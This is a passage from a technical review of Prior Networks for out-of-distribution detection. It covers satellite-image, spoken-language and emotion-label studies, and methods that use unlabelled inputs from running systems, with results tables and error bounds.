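A grower would probably worry more about an unknown leaf disease than about a photograph of a car, and the disease would appear on the same trees and in the same kind of photograph as the known ones. Shah removed the dataset's rarer classes and did not use them as test outliers, so the near-perfect scores provide little evidence about detecting new diseases.

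### Satellite images

Satellite image classifiers encounter unfamiliar land types, regions and sensors. A 2025 review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, says that out-of-distribution detection has received relatively little attention in this field, but some of the most detailed applied tests of Prior Networks use satellite images. Most of these tests use So2Sat LCZ42, a dataset of about half a million small satellite images in 17 local climate zones. Ten of the zones are urban, six are other kinds of land and one is water.

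In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Satellite Image Classification*, Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues (2021) compared a Prior Network that used corner targets with a binary classifier trained to separate the same in-domain data from the same outliers. They tested both models on regions that appeared in training and on new regions. The table gives AUROC, computed from mutual information for the Prior Network.

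| In-domain data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Binary, known regions | Prior Network, known regions | Binary, new regions | Prior Network, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Other land | Water | 91.9 | 99.2 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel | 73.8 | 93.9 | 60.3 | 81.8 |
| Urban and vegetation | Rock and pavement | Water | 86.4 | 95.6 | 53.7 | 87.0 |

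The Prior Network did best in every comparison, although in theory it has no advantage over a binary classifier trained with the same outliers. It probably did better partly because it also learned to classify the climate zones, which may have given it better features, while the binary classifier learned only to separate familiar images from outliers. The scoring method may also have hurt the binary classifier's results. Gawlikowski and colleagues used its "maximum probability", and if that means the larger of its two outputs, an image that it confidently rejected would count as familiar.

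Every score was lower in new regions. A known climate zone can look unfamiliar in a new city, so the detector has to distinguish new kinds of land from familiar kinds in new places.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection for Remote Sensing*, a companion paper by Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues, shows how much the results depend on the choice of outliers. It keeps urban land as the in-domain data and swaps the roles of water and other land. It also tests a forward-KL Prior Network and an evidential network, which needs no outliers. The scores are AUROCs based on mutual information.

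| Training outliers | Test outliers | Corner targets | Forward KL | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other land | Water | 99.4 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| Water | Other land | 89.5 | 34.2 | 71.8 |
| Green channel | Blue channel | 95.5 | 12.3 | 58.2 |

Six kinds of land worked better as training outliers than water alone, which fits the earlier evidence that variety helps. But other land may also be harder to tell from cities than water is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The forward-KL scores below 50 resemble the result for noisy digits, probably because many climate zones look alike at ten metres per pixel.

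The same paper reports a precision of about 10^16 for one urban image, an extreme case of a precision that can't be a count of examples. Gawlikowski and colleagues call the need for outliers in training "the largest restriction of the method".

*An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues, 2022) divided the classes of two aerial-photograph datasets into in-domain data, training outliers and test outliers. Prior Networks scored above 90 on one dataset and at least 95 on the other, and the choice of loss made little difference. The loss mattered more on So2Sat, where the images are coarser and the classes more alike.

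Gawlikowski and colleagues argue in the journal paper that a Prior Network trained on Europe, with Africa as the outliers, could handle images from Asia, but their results are mixed. Detection was poor when the in-domain cities were in China and Japan, the training outliers came from South America, Africa and the Middle East, and the test cities were mostly in Europe and North America. They suggest that the training outliers were too diverse to give a useful boundary. Varied outliers may therefore not help if the network can still separate them from the in-domain images by features that the test images don't share.

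### Speech and text

Language poses a different problem, because part of a sentence can be unfamiliar while the rest is ordinary. A voice assistant given the request "Reserve at Mario's Italiano for 1 pm" must label each word, for example as part of a restaurant name or a time. New names appear constantly, and users invent their own, such as "happy hours" for a playlist.

In *Modeling Token-level Uncertainty to Learn Unknown Concepts in SLU*, Shen, Chen and Jin (2020) adapted the Prior Network to spoken language understanding but had no outliers to train on. They trained a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, with ordinary cross-entropy. They then exponentiated its logits to get a Dirichlet for each word and used differential entropy as the uncertainty score. Without outliers, the loss doesn't determine the Dirichlet's precision, so this is not a Prior Network in the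 full sense.

To compensate, they added a small matrix that lowers the concentration parameters. The network learns this matrix by maximising the Dirichlet's entropy on familiar sentences, with the size of the change limited to 10 per cent. When a word's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system uses the sentence's grammar to find the rest of the phrase, so the assistant can ask about it.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets of commands and travel requests. They altered two of the datasets by inserting names from crowd workers. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. All three methods use grammar to complete the phrase.

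| Dataset | Training sentences | Softmax confidence | Dirichlet entropy | Dirichlet entropy, with matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Learning | 1,534 | 40.4 | 45.4 | 48.5 |
| Snips | 13,084 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| ATIS (air travel) | 4,478 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 49.6 |

The first two methods use the same trained network, so the size of its logits must have contained some information that softmax discards. Pearce and colleagues saw weaker activations on unfamiliar images, and this may be the same effect in language. Even the best method had a precision of only 38 to 49 per cent, so more than half of the concepts it extracted were wrong, which would annoy users.

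Speech datasets can also include several labels for the same input, which image datasets usually lack. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) uses a Dirichlet prior network to predict a separate distribution over emotion labels for each utterance. The average of a few people's labels is an unreliable estimate of how listeners in general would label the utterance. The Dirichlet can represent that uncertainty, which is a different purpose from recognising unfamiliar speech.

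None of these studies applies a Prior Network to a large language model. Ulmer (2024) discusses Prior Networks in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, but for large language models uses a second model that takes the question and the generated answer and predicts how much confidence the answer deserves. This works even when the user can't inspect or retrain the language model, whereas a Prior Network needs access to the logits and a fixed set of classes.

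### Unlabelled inputs from a running system

A system already in use receives the unfamiliar inputs that matter to its owner, mixed with familiar ones. If a share π of the unlabelled inputs are outliers, the density of the mixture is

p_mix(x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)

One could simply use the whole mixture as the outlier training set. Substituting it into the earlier formula for an ideal reverse-KL Prior Network gives

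w(x) = p_in(x) / ( p_in(x) + γ[(1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)] )

This still depends on x only through p_in(x)/p_out(x), so the ranking of inputs is the same as with clean outliers. With three classes, β = 100, γ = 1 and a mixture that is half outliers, the precision for a clearly familiar input falls from 103 to 70, while the precision for a pure outlier stays at 3. Even if only 1 per cent of the mixture are outliers, the precision for the familiar input is 53, but the network would have only 100 outliers to learn from in every 10,000 inputs.

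Other methods try to separate the mixture. WOODS trains a detector to reject as much of it as possible, subject to limits on how many labelled in-domain inputs it rejects and how badly it classifies them. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, first pick out the likely outliers:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data. Average the gradient of its loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.
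2. Compute the gradient for each unlabelled input, treating the predicted label as correct.
3. Take the median of these gradients for each weight, and measure how far the medians lie from the average in step 1.
4. Set aside the inputs whose removal would reduce this distance most. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the distance stops falling appreciably.
5. Train a binary detector to separate the labelled data from the inputs set aside.

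The simulated mixture was half CIFAR images and half outliers. The table gives the average percentage of outliers accepted at the usual 95 per cent threshold, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without the mixture | 10.3 | 42.8 |
| Outlier Exposure on the mixture | 6.2 | 14.3 |
| WOODS | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Medix | 0.8 | 5.4 |

Outlier Exposure did well without sorting, as the formula would suggest, and methods with sorting did better. But each mixture contained outliers from the dataset used in the test, so these scores measure how well a detector learns a shift that will recur. In Shah's plant study, the outliers in the mixture and the test came from different sources, and WOODS had AUROCs of 76 to 87, compared with averages of about 98 or 99 here. Abbas and colleagues report that Medix also beat competing methods in an additional test with outliers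 from a new source.

The paper proves limits on the errors of an ideal version of the filter, but they can both be informative only when outliers make up between a third and a half of the mixture. If π is the fraction of outliers, the bound on the fraction of familiar inputs wrongly removed includes π/(1 − π), which reaches 1 when π is a half. The bound on the fraction of outliers missed includes (1 − π)/(2π), which is above 1 when π is less than a third. When π is 1 per cent, this second term is 49.5, so the theorem doesn't rule out missing every outlier.

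Collecting outliers this way requires a system that people already use and whose early mistakes they can tolerate. A screening programme might have human graders check every image while the outliers are being collected, but an alarm for a rare and dangerous fault has to work from the start. The shift must also recur, because examples of a one-off event arrive too late to help with it. And if the familiar inputs have changed since training, perhaps because of a new camera, the filter may remove them as outliers.

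### Outliers that nobody can collect

Developers can easily gather some unfamiliar inputs in advance, such as images from other sensors, photographs of other crops or questions outside an assistant's subject. The retina study suggests that this is worth doing for each source the system is likely to encounter.

There are no examples of a new disease or a fault that has never occurred. One option is to hold out some known classes and use them as the outliers, as in the aerial-photograph tests. The classifier then can't name those classes, unless a second network detects the outliers. This approach also assumes that the new class will differ from the familiar ones in the same ways as the held-out classes. Random noise is a poor alternative, judging by the earlier test on motor-current data.

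In nearly all these tests, researchers chose the shifts themselves, often for convenience, for example by treating the blue channel of an image as a new sensor. The tests therefore can't show which shifts a working system would meet, or how often. The frequency strongly affects what share of the flagged images are unfamiliar. If 1 per cent of 10,000 retina images came from a source like Messidor, the detector would flag about 17 of those 100 images at the 5 per cent threshold, along with 495 familiar ones.

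None of these studies ran a Prior Network in live use. The retina images came from a real screening programme, but the researchers tested the networks on stored images and did not measure how many wrong referrals the system would have prevented or how much work it would have given the graders.
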